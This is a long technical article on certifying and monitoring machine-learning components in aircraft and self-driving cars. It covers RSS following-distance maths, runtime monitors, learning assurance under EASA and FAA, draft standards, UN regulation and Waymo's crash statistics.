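The combined system matches the table at every point and takes less than a tenth of a millisecond to produce an answer on a workstation. The guarantee does not cover inputs between points. The software moves these to the nearest point, whereas the original systems interpolate. The version for turns also assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second.

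The memory saving is less convincing because Christensen and colleagues compare the sizes of their safety nets with the 4 GiB of the fuller system. Storing only the best advice at each point of the simplified tables, at one byte per point, would take about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, less than the safety nets take. Compression would matter more for the full system for turns, which they estimate has about 1.2 billion points in each part, but they have not tested the method at that scale.

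The method also needs a table that gives the correct answer for every possible input. Christensen and colleagues have such a table because they assume that both aircraft broadcast their positions, which reduces an encounter to a few numbers. Nobody could make one for camera images of pedestrians.

### A safe distance to the car ahead

Cars can't rely on other vehicles to broadcast their positions, but engineers can still write exact rules for how a car should behave around the objects it detects. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) turns its five common-sense rules into mathematics, starting with "Do not hit someone from behind." The rules can't stop other drivers from hitting the car, so they are meant to ensure that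 the car never causes a crash.

For a car following another, the worst case is that the lead car brakes hard while the follower is still speeding up. The follower then reacts and brakes more gently. The smallest safe gap is

*vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² ÷ (2*b*) − *u*² ÷ (2*B*),

where *v* is the follower's speed, *u* the lead car's speed, *ρ* the response time, *a* the follower's greatest acceleration during that time, *b* the braking it guarantees afterwards, and *B* the hardest braking it expects from the lead car. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

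Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and lead braking of 8 m/s². The gap is

10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres,

or about 40.4 metres. The first three terms are the follower's stopping distance, and the last is the lead car's.

If the gap falls below this, the follower must react within the response time and then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. This provably prevents it from hitting the lead car, because the gap must become unsafe before any crash, and the formula guarantees that the required braking is still enough when it first does. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies rules of this kind, including for two cars driving towards each other.

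Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that RSS is more a way to break safety down into conditions that software can check than a method of driving. A monitor can therefore check any planner against these conditions, whether the planner is learned or designed.

The guarantee depends on the assumed numbers. If the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 5 fewer metres, and in the worst case the follower hits it at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). Assuming the lead car could stop instantly would prevent this but increase the required gap to 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because they determine how cautiously everyone has to drive.

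### The same rule without the lead car

Suppose the cars are 40.4 metres apart and the detector loses the lead car just as it starts to brake at 8 m/s². The lead car stops after 25 metres, so its rear bumper is 65.4 metres ahead of where the follower's front was when the braking began. The road is empty in the perceived scene, so the formula sets no limit. The follower carries on at 20 m/s and hits the stationary car 3.3 seconds after the braking began. A monitor that used the same perceived scene would have approved every command.

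A shorter lapse in detection can still cause a crash. If the detector finds the lead car again after one second, the follower has already travelled 20 metres. After another half second to respond, braking at the required 4 m/s² still leads to a crash at 10.8 m/s (39 km/h), while braking at 8 m/s² would stop the car 10 metres short. A wrong speed measurement can also make the monitor accept an unsafe gap. If the lead car is travelling at 15 m/s but the system measures 20 m/s, the monitor accepts a gap of 40.4 metres when the safe gap is 51.3 metres.

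RSS requires the car to allow for somebody emerging at a reasonable speed from any area that the software has identified as hidden from its sensors, such as the space behind a parked van. But if the detector misses a pedestrian in plain view, the software treats that piece of road as clear and does not slow the car for them.

Monitors therefore protect well against bad planning and vehicle control when the information about the surroundings is right. They protect much less against errors in that information if it comes from the component they are supposed to check. In the example above, the proof of the following-distance rule is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the actual road because the monitor's information leaves out the car.

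### Separate sensors and majority votes

One remedy is to give the monitor its own source of data about the road. Nagarajan and colleagues note that engineers can apply run-time assurance to a sensor-fusion algorithm as well as to a controller, but the monitor then needs trusted data from another source. Under F3269, the trusted parts may use only data that has passed an input check.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three sensing systems based on different technologies, with a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each system misses a danger with probability *p*, and reports a false one with probability *p*, the chance of either error in the vote is at most

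6*cp*²,

where *c* is 1 if the errors are independent and larger if they tend to coincide. Unlike the arrangement in which either of two channels can stop the car, the vote reduces false alarms as well as misses. With *p* = 10⁻⁵ per hour and *c* = 1, the limit is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets their target of 10⁻⁹. They conclude that testing each system for around 100,000 hours would do.

But *c* can be much larger than 1. If the correlation between the systems' errors is 0.01, Gottschalk and colleagues' formula gives a *c* of about 1,000, which raises the limit to 6 × 10⁻⁷, or 600 times the target.

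Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that bad weather affects the sensors differently. A camera may miss an object in fog, while a lidar may report one that isn't there because its pulses reflect off droplets. They add that sensors in bad conditions would report high speeds as dangerous, so the car would slow down. This is plausible for fog that the system detects. But the snow tests described earlier give reason for doubt, since lidar and radar also missed more cars in heavy snow.

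### Unfamiliar inputs and false alarms

A monitor can also check whether perception is working in conditions it was trained for. This check, called out-of-distribution detection, is meant to flag inputs that differ too much from the training data, so that the vehicle can slow down or hand over control before the network makes a mistake.

The input checks in F3269 are a simpler version of this. For example, software rejects a compass heading outside 0 to 360 degrees and compares independent measurements with a model of how the aircraft can move. Similar checks could catch a tracked car whose position jumps 20 metres between frames. They could not catch a pedestrian the detector missed, because there would be no measurement to check. Checking the range of pixel values would not reveal an unfamiliar object either, because its image consists of ordinary pixel values.

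Learned checks can look for subtler differences, but the lidar tests on ladders and shopping trolleys showed that they may cause many false alarms. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report that assessed run-time assurance among other methods, recommends further research on real-time monitoring.

Even a very low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks ten plans a second and wrongly rejects one in a million. It will raise one false alarm every 28 hours of driving, or about 1,100 a day across 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours. If the planner produces a dangerous plan once in 10,000 hours, the monitor will raise about 360 false alarms for every dangerous plan.

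Each false alarm may cause hard braking, which is dangerous at high speed with another car close behind. Uber's software delayed emergency braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms, and that delay was part of the events leading to the crash in Tempe. ASTM advises designers to set the threshold so that the rate of false alarms is acceptable, and to prevent rapid switching between the two functions. A gentler intervention, such as the gradual blending tested on the X-62A, makes a false alarm less harmful but has to start earlier.

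### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo has the most prominent monitor on public roads. In 2025 it described a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that checks the trajectories from its learned driving model. In August 2026 Waymo called the layer independent, describing it as a "separate, AI-based safety system" and a "hard backstop" against any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer checks plans against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

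So the layer may include equations like those of RSS, but it also needs learned components. Engineers can design the limits even if the software that applies them is partly learned. The car can calculate whether a planned turn needs more grip than the tyres have, but to check whether a plan breaks the law on school buses, it needs a learned component to tell whether the vehicle ahead is a school bus.

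The harm that a learned component's mistakes can do depends on its role in the monitor. If a learned check can only reject plans that the designed checks have already accepted, its mistakes cannot weaken those checks. At worst, it stops the car unnecessarily or adds no protection. But if a learned component decides which objects are present or which law applies, its mistake can let a dangerous plan through. Waymo does not explain which of these roles learning has in its layer.

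It is also unclear how independent the layer is of the main system's perception. Waymo checks trajectories using objects that the driving model produces, and according to the 2025 description, the model also produces "signals for trajectory validation". The layer therefore seems to rely at least partly on the perception of the system it checks. If that perception missed a pedestrian, the layer could approve a path through them, just as the RSS monitor approved the path into the missing car. Neither description mentions separate sensors or a separate detector for the layer, gives figures for how often it intervenes, or explains what the car does after the layer rejects a plan.

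Waymo had first described the layer before the 2026 recalls over flood water and closed motorway lanes, which suggest that a backstop can have gaps. If the cars on the motorway failed to recognise the construction zone, a monitor using the same perception would have failed too. The flood is harder to explain as a perception failure. The car had detected the water, so the layer could have had the information it needed to reject the plan, provided that its checks covered flooded roads.

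## Certifying learned components in civil aircraft

A monitored network can be exempted from the strictest development rules only if the aircraft has a simpler system to fall back on. Otherwise the developer has to convince the regulator that the network itself is safe. Civil aviation has detailed rules for approving software, but they were designed for software that people write from requirements and can explain line by line.

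### From hazard to line of code

The process starts with a functional hazard assessment, before anybody writes code. For each function of the aircraft, engineers work out how the aircraft, crew and passengers would be affected in each phase of flight if the function stopped working, or if it went wrong without anyone noticing. The worst effect determines the design assurance level (DAL).

| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise in the code |
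|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement and branch, and each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement and branch |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No set amount |
| E | No safety effect | Nothing |

The last column comes from DO-178C, the software standard that American and European regulators both accept. Suppose an aircraft has to warn its crew when it is low with the wheels up. Engineers turn this into a software requirement to sound the warning below 500 feet if the landing gear is not locked down, then into a more detailed requirement that names the variables, and finally into code:

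if height < 500 and gear is not locked, sound the warning.

Every requirement must trace to code, and all code must trace back to a requirement. A single test at 400 feet with the wheels up runs every statement, which is enough for level C. Level B also needs a test in which the warning stays silent. Level A needs three tests (400 feet with wheels up, 600 feet with wheels up, and 400 feet with wheels down) to show that height and gear each affect the warning. Code that the requirements-based tests never run may do something that isn't in the requirements.

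A DAL is a grade of development rigour. Regulators accept careful development, traced and reviewed at each step, as grounds for confidence in the code, and do not require a measured failure rate. At level A, measuring one would take the billions of hours of testing that the 3/*p* rule implies. A developer who can't do the tracing loses those grounds for confidence and again faces the problem of testing for that long.

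### Where the trace ends

According to the FAA's 2024 roadmap, developers of a trained network cannot trace requirements below the level of the whole network. They can still write a requirement for the network as a whole, for example that it must find a runway's corners to within two pixels. In ordinary software, they would then derive more detailed requirements and explain how these together meet the original. In a trained network, the next level of detail is the weights, and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves or show that thousands of weights together meet the requirement.

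The program that multiplies pixel values by weights is conventional software, so the usual certification methods still work on it. Engineers can trace the program to the mathematical definition of the network. This lets them show that the aircraft runs the network that came out of training, but not that training produced the right network.

Code coverage also becomes meaningless for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. A photograph of an empty sky would be enough, but it would not test whether the network recognises a helicopter at dusk.

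The FAA also expects trouble with failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part can fail, because engineers may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance. It suggests extensive stress tests of the network, followed by tests of the system and the aircraft. The FAA thinks the regulations should still be adequate, since they require equipment to do its job and keep the risk from failures acceptable without prescribing how to build it. Developers lack an accepted way to show that a network meets these requirements, and *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* recommends new AI-specific standards for this.

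Run-time assurance avoids part of the problem, but the FAA wants to know why a backup that guarantees safe performance isn't the primary system. This is easy to answer for some backups, such as the F-16's ground-collision system, which can pull the aircraft up but can't fly the mission.

### Learning assurance, step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance" as a substitute for the missing trace. It consists of planned steps that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The finished network must also meet its requirements, work on inputs it was not trained on, and tolerate disturbances.

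Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, which runs down from aircraft requirements to code and back up through tests of the code, the system and the aircraft. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, whose runway detector was described earlier, added a second V to cover the learning process, making a W. They published their first report in March 2020 and worked on a second from July 2020 to May 2021.

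For a camera system that warns a pilot about other aircraft, for example, the developers first write requirements for the network and define its operational design domain. They might specify daylight, visibility of at least 5 kilometres, and the share of light aircraft that the network must detect at a given distance. This step is close to ordinary engineering, but the requirements must include statistical performance measures.

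The data come next, and they partly replace detailed requirements. Developers have to state what makes the data complete, accurate and correctly labelled, and then check the data against those criteria. If the design domain includes low sun over snow, the images must include it too. Developers also divide the images into separate sets for training, choosing between versions of the network, and final testing.

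The developers then choose the network's structure and loss function for training, and record enough to trace the finished model back through each training run to the raw data. They must also identify the training software and hardware, but EASA requires them to qualify these tools only if they want to use the training process as evidence. EASA prefers to rely on the tools as little as possible and to check the frozen trained model.

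That check is the middle peak of the W. The developers test the trained model on data it has not seen, estimate how well it will perform on new inputs, and measure how much small changes such as image noise affect its output.

The second V puts the model into the aircraft. Training normally runs on large computers, but the aircraft carries a much smaller one that may need a simplified model. For example, storing weights between −1 and 1 as 8-bit numbers rounds them to steps of about 0.008. Developers must document every such conversion and show that it has not made the network worse. DO-178C then applies to the software, and DO-254, its counterpart for electronic hardware, applies to the chip. After that, developers test the whole system again.

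EASA also requires that engineers have enough insight into the network to investigate a fault, that pilots can understand its output, and that the system records data for monitoring and accident investigation. If nobody can fully explain the network, EASA expects further measures to reduce the remaining risk. Heat maps can help by showing which parts of an image influenced the output, but they don't let engineers trace a weight back to a requirement.

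### What a test set can promise

EASA asks developers to put a number on generalisation, a network's ability to handle inputs outside its training data. One standard formula for *N* test images is

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/*δ*) ÷ 2*N*),

which holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*. Suppose the traffic detector misses the aircraft in 1% of 10,000 test images. With *δ* = 0.05, the second term is √(3.0 ÷ 20,000) = 0.012, so with 95% confidence the true rate is at most 2.2%. A million images would lower the limit to 1.1%.

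The formula assumes that the test images are an independent sample of what the camera will see in service, and that the developers have not used them to improve the network. Ten thousand consecutive frames of the same glider against the same cloud would not be an independent sample. Applying the formula is therefore easier than justifying its assumptions, and most of the argument concerns where the images came from. EASA set up a research project called MLEAP to look for practical ways of meeting such requirements, including ways to judge whether a dataset is complete and representative.

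### Two regulators, two routes

EASA is writing general guidance before it approves many products. The FAA prefers to work out what evidence is needed on individual projects and generalise later. Under its "issue paper" process, a company and the FAA agree in writing how the company will show that a novel design meets the existing rules.

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, used this process for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude and replaces an algorithm that needs a lot of computing. The network is only DAL D because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins submitted a description of the network, its design domain, its training data and its test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out the means of compliance, which is an agreement on what evidence will count. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, do not report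 that the product has entered service.

The FAA wants to begin with functions like this one and move to more critical ones as experience grows. Starting with less critical functions also makes testing more feasible. For large aircraft, regulators associate major failures with a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and demonstrating that rate would take about 300,000 hours without a failure. In 2024 the FAA thought that harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. It expected systems that keep learning in flight to remain a research topic for more than three years.

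Even a frozen model must be assured again each time its developer retrains it, so aircraft developers would find it hard to update their models as quickly as robotaxi companies do. The FAA wants methods that make the effort of approving a revision proportional to its risk.

### ARP6983/ED-324

Both regulators take part in a joint committee that SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, set up in 2019. The committee is drafting a standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The draft adopts the W-shaped process. It treats a network and the processing of its data as one "machine learning constituent", a level between the system and the ordinary software and hardware. A conventional hazard assessment still sets the DAL.

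According to *ARP6983 / ED-324*, SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 presentation to the FAA, the first issue of the standard covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning, up to DAL C. Developers cannot use it for components that the hazard assessment places at DAL A or B. The committee left reinforcement learning for a second issue.

Neither limit depends on what the network does.

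| Learned component | Job | Training | Could the first issue apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic detector that advises a pilot | Perception | Supervised | Yes, at DAL C |
| Runway detector that guides an automatic landing | Perception | Supervised | Not if a failure could be catastrophic |
| Collins's altitude network | Planning advice | Probably supervised | Yes, at DAL D |
| Small drone's controller, trained by imitation | Vehicle control | Supervised | Yes, if it is DAL C or below |
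| The same controller, trained by trial and error | Vehicle control | Reinforcement | No |

The drone rows are realistic because the FAA considers that DAL D may be enough for a system on a small uncrewed aircraft, even if the system's failure could lead to loss of control.

In practice the limit on training favours perception, because detectors normally use supervised learning, whereas the racing drones and fighter agents described earlier learned to fly by reinforcement learning. To bring a learned controller within the first issue, developers would have to train it on an expert's commands and accept the weaknesses of imitation learning. The limit on criticality affects both perception and control, since it excludes landing cameras as well as an airliner's flight controls.

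The standard, ED-324, is late. In August 2025 the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page listed it as a draft, due on 31 December. A separate report on what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, so the second issue may not appear for some time.

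Publication alone won't settle the matter. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has doubts about the draft's emphasis on the development process and would rather evaluate the finished network. The FAA wants each developer to set requirements for six characteristics:

- how closely the output matches the expected output in the data
- how the network behaves inside and outside its design domain
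- how large its errors are likely to be in use
- how much statistical confidence the results deserve
- how far a small change in the input alters the output
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

The two approaches overlap, since learning assurance also includes tests of the finished model. But a network with excellent results and a poorly documented dataset could pass under one approach and fail under the other, as could a network with mediocre results and impeccable records. A company that wants to sell in both markets would have to satisfy both approaches.

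### EASA's levels and its new rules

EASA also classifies AI systems by what is left for people to do. Its paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities lists four levels (EASA, 2026). A Level 0 system gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision. A Level 1 system assists a person. A Level 2 system can decide or act automatically while a person oversees it. A Level 3 system, which EASA calls advanced automation, works with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels are separate from DALs. A Level 1 system that only displays information could have a high DAL if misleading information might cause a crash.

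For now, EASA's guidance is in a series of concept papers. EASA describes Issue 02, from March 2024, as a first, not yet definitive set of objectives for Levels 1 and 2. A project team can still cite it in the documents that set the terms for a particular approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning, and none at DAL A or B. EASA also does not allow a network to be treated less rigorously merely because it is a small part of a larger system.

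EASA (2026) released Issue 03 as a proposal in June, with comments open until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, Level 3, and symbolic AI (systems that reason with written rules and logic). It covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Developers of learned flight controllers can now see what EASA might require, but they have no industry standard for meeting those requirements, and a proposed concept paper does not lift the initial limits on approval.

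EASA is developing binding rules separately. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents it as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes its scope as general standards for systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them, which correspond to Levels 1 and 2. Public comments closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet published its responses or a second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

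The delay to ED-324 matters because EASA wants the standard in time to support these rules. If the rules come first, developers could face requirements that industry has no agreed method of meeting.

### Daedalean's traffic detector

Daedalean's traffic detector is the learned component most likely to pass under these restrictions. It uses a camera on the aircraft to detect gliders, birds and other objects that may not broadcast their position, and it alerts the pilot. The network is frozen, and the pilot decides what to do. Daedalean also helped EASA develop the process that the regulators are applying to the detector.

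There are two versions, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters, both intended for DAL C. The FAA and EASA are assessing them at the same time so that each can follow the other's work. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the company hoped for a certificate by early 2025. By June 2025, two of four audits were complete and the certificate was expected at the end of the year, according to AIN's *situational intelligence certifiable ai empowering pilots* (2025).

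In October 2025, AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* reported that the same two audits had been passed, that a third was due to have begun in the summer, and that no safety-critical AI had been certified anywhere in civil aviation. Nobody appears to have announced a certificate for the detector since. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected EASA to approve systems that warn of a runway overrun first, followed by traffic detection.

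Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told AOPA that nobody had tried the new concepts in practice before this project, so the regulators have been working out the method along the way. The missed dates do not show that the network failed an audit. Destinus, a European maker of uncrewed aircraft, agreed to buy Daedalean in 2025, and Vertical reported that the sale should close by the end of the year. Destinus plans to use the technology in its own aircraft, which may shift Daedalean's priorities.

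Gouverneur emphasises that the system is predictable, since the same input always produces the same output. This helps engineers reproduce a fault, but it doesn't let them predict what the network will do with an untested image. The requirements on data and generalisation are meant to address that problem.

### A runway-alignment system at level A

The hardest case so far is a hypothetical system that would keep an aircraft's nose pointing along the runway after touchdown. Paul, Prince and colleagues, most of whom work for GE Aerospace, describe it in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026). The FAA published the study in July, with a notice that it is not FAA policy.

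Three cameras, on the nose and each wing, feed three perception units. In each unit, a filter rejects unusual images and a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle of its nose. The flight management system compares the three pairs of estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. Only perception is learned, as in the camera landings described earlier.

The hazard assessment considers four failures. The whole system can lose steering or steer wrongly, and the perception units together can give no data or dangerously misleading data. Paul and colleagues class all four as catastrophic during landing, which makes the system DAL A. They reach the same result even when a person can override the autopilot.

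The example network has only about 2,300 adjustable numbers. Software crops each image, converts it to greyscale and shrinks it to 8 by 16 pixels. The training set contains 179,327 simulated images of a single runway, taken from the right wing of a simulated Cessna. The network's average squared error was 2.7 to 3.7 in daylight and 15.7 at night. A version trained only on morning images had an error of 2.3 in the morning and 103 at night, so accuracy depended heavily on how well the training data matched the conditions of use. These errors combine distance and angle, so they can't be converted into metres from the centreline.

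The study replaces the missing trace with the Overarching Properties, a framework that the FAA and NASA are considering for software that existing standards don't fit. Developers have to argue, with evidence, that a product has three properties. "Intent" means that its specified behaviour is what people want. "Correctness" means that it behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions. "Innocuity" means that any part of it the specification doesn't require does no unacceptable harm.

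The third property is the difficult one for neural networks. In ordinary software, engineers can look for code that no requirement calls for, then remove it or show that it is harmless. Nobody can divide a network into required and surplus parts, so Paul and colleagues instead list the ways in which the network could contribute to a hazard, including a wrong answer to a normal image, and demand a requirement that addresses each one. If the network cannot meet that requirement, something downstream must. They concede that it is hard to prove such a list complete.

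One of their requirements is that the training data include all known variations that could affect the output, apart from deliberate attacks. Another, for the flight management system, is that there be an announcement if all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This would not catch two units that agree on a wrong answer. The correlations that Gottschalk and colleagues measured make that a real possibility if all three networks learned from the same images, and the study doesn't require the networks to differ. At ten cycles a second, an airliner rolling at 60 m/s would also travel 60 metres before the announcement. With nobody on board to respond, another system would still have to straighten the aircraft.

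Paul and colleagues call the redundancy a simple illustration and do not supply the evidence that a real application would need. They do add a useful safeguard against developers tuning a network until it passes. Development and qualification must use logically separate datasets, with no access to each other's data. Images must also be processed identically in training, qualification and flight.

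They leave open how to define an unusual image precisely enough for the filter to reject it, how to test whether data represent a complicated environment, and how to assign a network a failure probability, as engineers do for an ordinary sensor. The last question arises because a network can be wrong even when its code has no fault and it runs exactly as trained. In that respect it is more like a sensor than a program, so safety engineers would need its error rate before they could calculate how often the three units together will mislead the autopilot.

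## Approving learned driving systems for the road

Road regulators mostly judge the whole vehicle, by how it drives and how its maker developed and tested it, whereas aviation regulators want evidence about the network itself. Road regulators seldom ask which parts are learned, so a car with a rule-based planner and a car with a single network that turns sensor data into a trajectory can come under the same rules.

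### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards for things such as brakes, lights and crash protection. They don't need federal approval before selling a car, but NHTSA can investigate and require a recall later. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 of these standards apply to new designs, including vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS), the regulators' term for a system that does all the driving in stated conditions. But the standards include no test of whether software can drive. In May 2026 there was still no federal safety rule for such systems, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). States can require permits, as California does.

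A company can put a retrained detector on the road without federal approval. If the cars then behave dangerously, NHTSA treats the behaviour as a safety defect, whichever component caused it. Waymo's school-bus recall is an example. Companies can fix faults quickly under this system, but they may discover some of them on public roads.

Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, wants independent experts to check companies' safety arguments so that these don't become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also wants companies to report their mileage, because crash counts mean little without it. NHTSA is updating its guidance on automated driving, which will be voluntary, and is taking comments until July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects regulatory documents, lists safety cases and testing methods among the possible chapters.

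### Type approval in Europe and China

Under type approval, a manufacturer cannot sell a model until a government authority has approved it. The EU has had specifications for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles since 2022, when the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. National authorities, or the testing organisations that work for them, assess each system. Driver-assistance systems come under separate rules because a person remains responsible for the driving.

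China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later. It specifies some manoeuvres in detail. If a person fails to take over when the system requires it, for example, the car must be able to change lanes, try to stop at the roadside and switch on its hazard lights. A car may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. Engineers could meet these requirements with written rules or a trained planner.

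### The UN regulation on automated driving

China's standard builds on a draft that governments negotiated at the United Nations. The draft has two versions with the same technical requirements, one for each of two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, a regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The EU, Japan and South Korea use this system. Under the 1998 treaty, whose parties include the United States and China, a regulation is a template that each country may put into its own law.

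The template is complete. The United States, China and the EU all voted for it on 24 June 2026, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The United Nations (2026) sent the binding version, UN Regulation No. 185, to the treaty's members on 30 July. It will take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

The regulation requires the car to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", but does not define that standard numerically. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and monitoring after approval. Auditors inspect the safety management system, which is the company's set of processes for developing, testing and updating the cars. The safety case is a written argument,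 with evidence, that a particular driving system is safe enough.

A safety case might claim that the car avoids pedestrians who step into the road at dusk. The argument would be that the car detects them early enough and then brakes in time. The evidence would come from detector tests, simulated encounters and test-track runs. The authority reviews the case and can run its own tests, and the manufacturer must report serious safety events once the cars are in service.

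Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, calls the approach technology-neutral. Learned parts are therefore assessed mainly through the audit and the safety case. An auditor could ask how the company chose its training recordings or how it decided a retrained model was ready. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers also have to show that their simulators are credible. This matters a great deal for neural networks because the choice of simulator greatly affected the results of Gao and colleagues' junction tests.

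Regulators are still working out what to ask about end-to-end systems. In October 2026, Japan submitted a paper listing three concerns: people can see little of how such a system makes decisions, its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. Japan proposes agreeing on the problems before drafting requirements. The subject is on the agenda for a meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December, but the final drafts of the next amendments may not arrive until January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

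Britain has raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the car, so that a supplier could sell it to several manufacturers. Its paper warns that the supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Even with separate approval, the authority would assess the driving system as a whole and would not approve its pedestrian detector on its own.

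### Five standards and two failures

The regulations leave much engineering detail to technical standards. Two failures in which the computers and code work as designed show what each standard contributes. In the first, a car's detector misses a pedestrian in a long dark coat at dusk. In the second, the car detects an oncoming van correctly, but its learned planner turns left across the van's path with too little room.

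ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. The rating sets how rigorous the development must be. If a memory fault corrupts the detector's weights and the car misses the pedestrian, the standard applies directly, and error-correcting memory is one remedy. The standard offers little help with the coat or the left turn, because nothing has malfunctioned in those cases. Under the standard, engineers also divide safety requirements among a system's parts. A single network has no separate parts, so the strictest requirement may apply to all of it.

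ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as dark clothing in poor light, and then improve the detector, add a sensor or restrict where the car may drive. The standard also covers unsafe behaviour caused by a poor specification, so it applies to the left turn if the planner's reward gave too little weight to the gap. Engineers normally trace a triggering condition to a weakness in one component, but with an end-to-end system they may learn only that the car drives badly at dusk.

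ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds requirements for AI components over their whole life, from the choice of data to monitoring in service. For a pedestrian detector, developers would specify the performance they need and check that the data include people in dark coats at dusk. For a planner, they would check the recorded turns or simulated traffic it learned from. In an end-to-end system, the AI component does nearly all of the driving, so its specification becomes almost as broad as "drive safely" and its data have to represent everything the car might meet.

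UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, lists the topics that a safety case for an autonomous vehicle must address. Its main technical contributor was Phil Koopman, who warned about the dangers of end-to-end learning. A company would have to argue, for example, that its car copes with people in unusual clothing and judges gaps in traffic safely. The standard does not prescribe a design or set a pass mark. A company with a modular system can give separate evidence for detection, prediction and planning, whereas a company with a single network has to rely more on tests of the complete car, with results grouped by situation.

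SAE International published the newest of the five, J3321, *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles*, in March 2026. It describes methods for checking AI systems and contains no mandatory requirements. It also covers AI tools used outside the car, including automatic labelling software and software that generates test scenarios. Labelling software might have the same trouble as the detector in recognising pedestrians in dark coats, and generated traffic that brakes too readily could make a reckless left turn look safe. Some checks are harder to apply to an end-to-end system, since testers cannot verify that a network reports every pedestrian within 60 metres if it outputs only a trajectory.

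### 275 million miles without a death

A company could try to avoid these difficulties by showing that its cars crash less than human drivers do. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated in 2016 how much driving this would take. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*p* rule introduced for detectors, the distance needed without a single death is

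−ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. One death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers requires many more miles, because the two death rates are close. Kalra and Paddock estimate about 11 billion miles for a test with an 80% chance of succeeding if the cars really are that much safer.

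Researchers concluded that companies could not prove their cars were safe by test driving them before putting them on sale. Test driving provides evidence sooner about less severe crashes, because they happen far more often.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance RAND calculated. At the national rate, human driving would have led to about three deaths over that distance. Waymo compares several kinds of injury crash with a human benchmark, but it does not compare deaths separately. The counts for the broad outcomes in the first three rows are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

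| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
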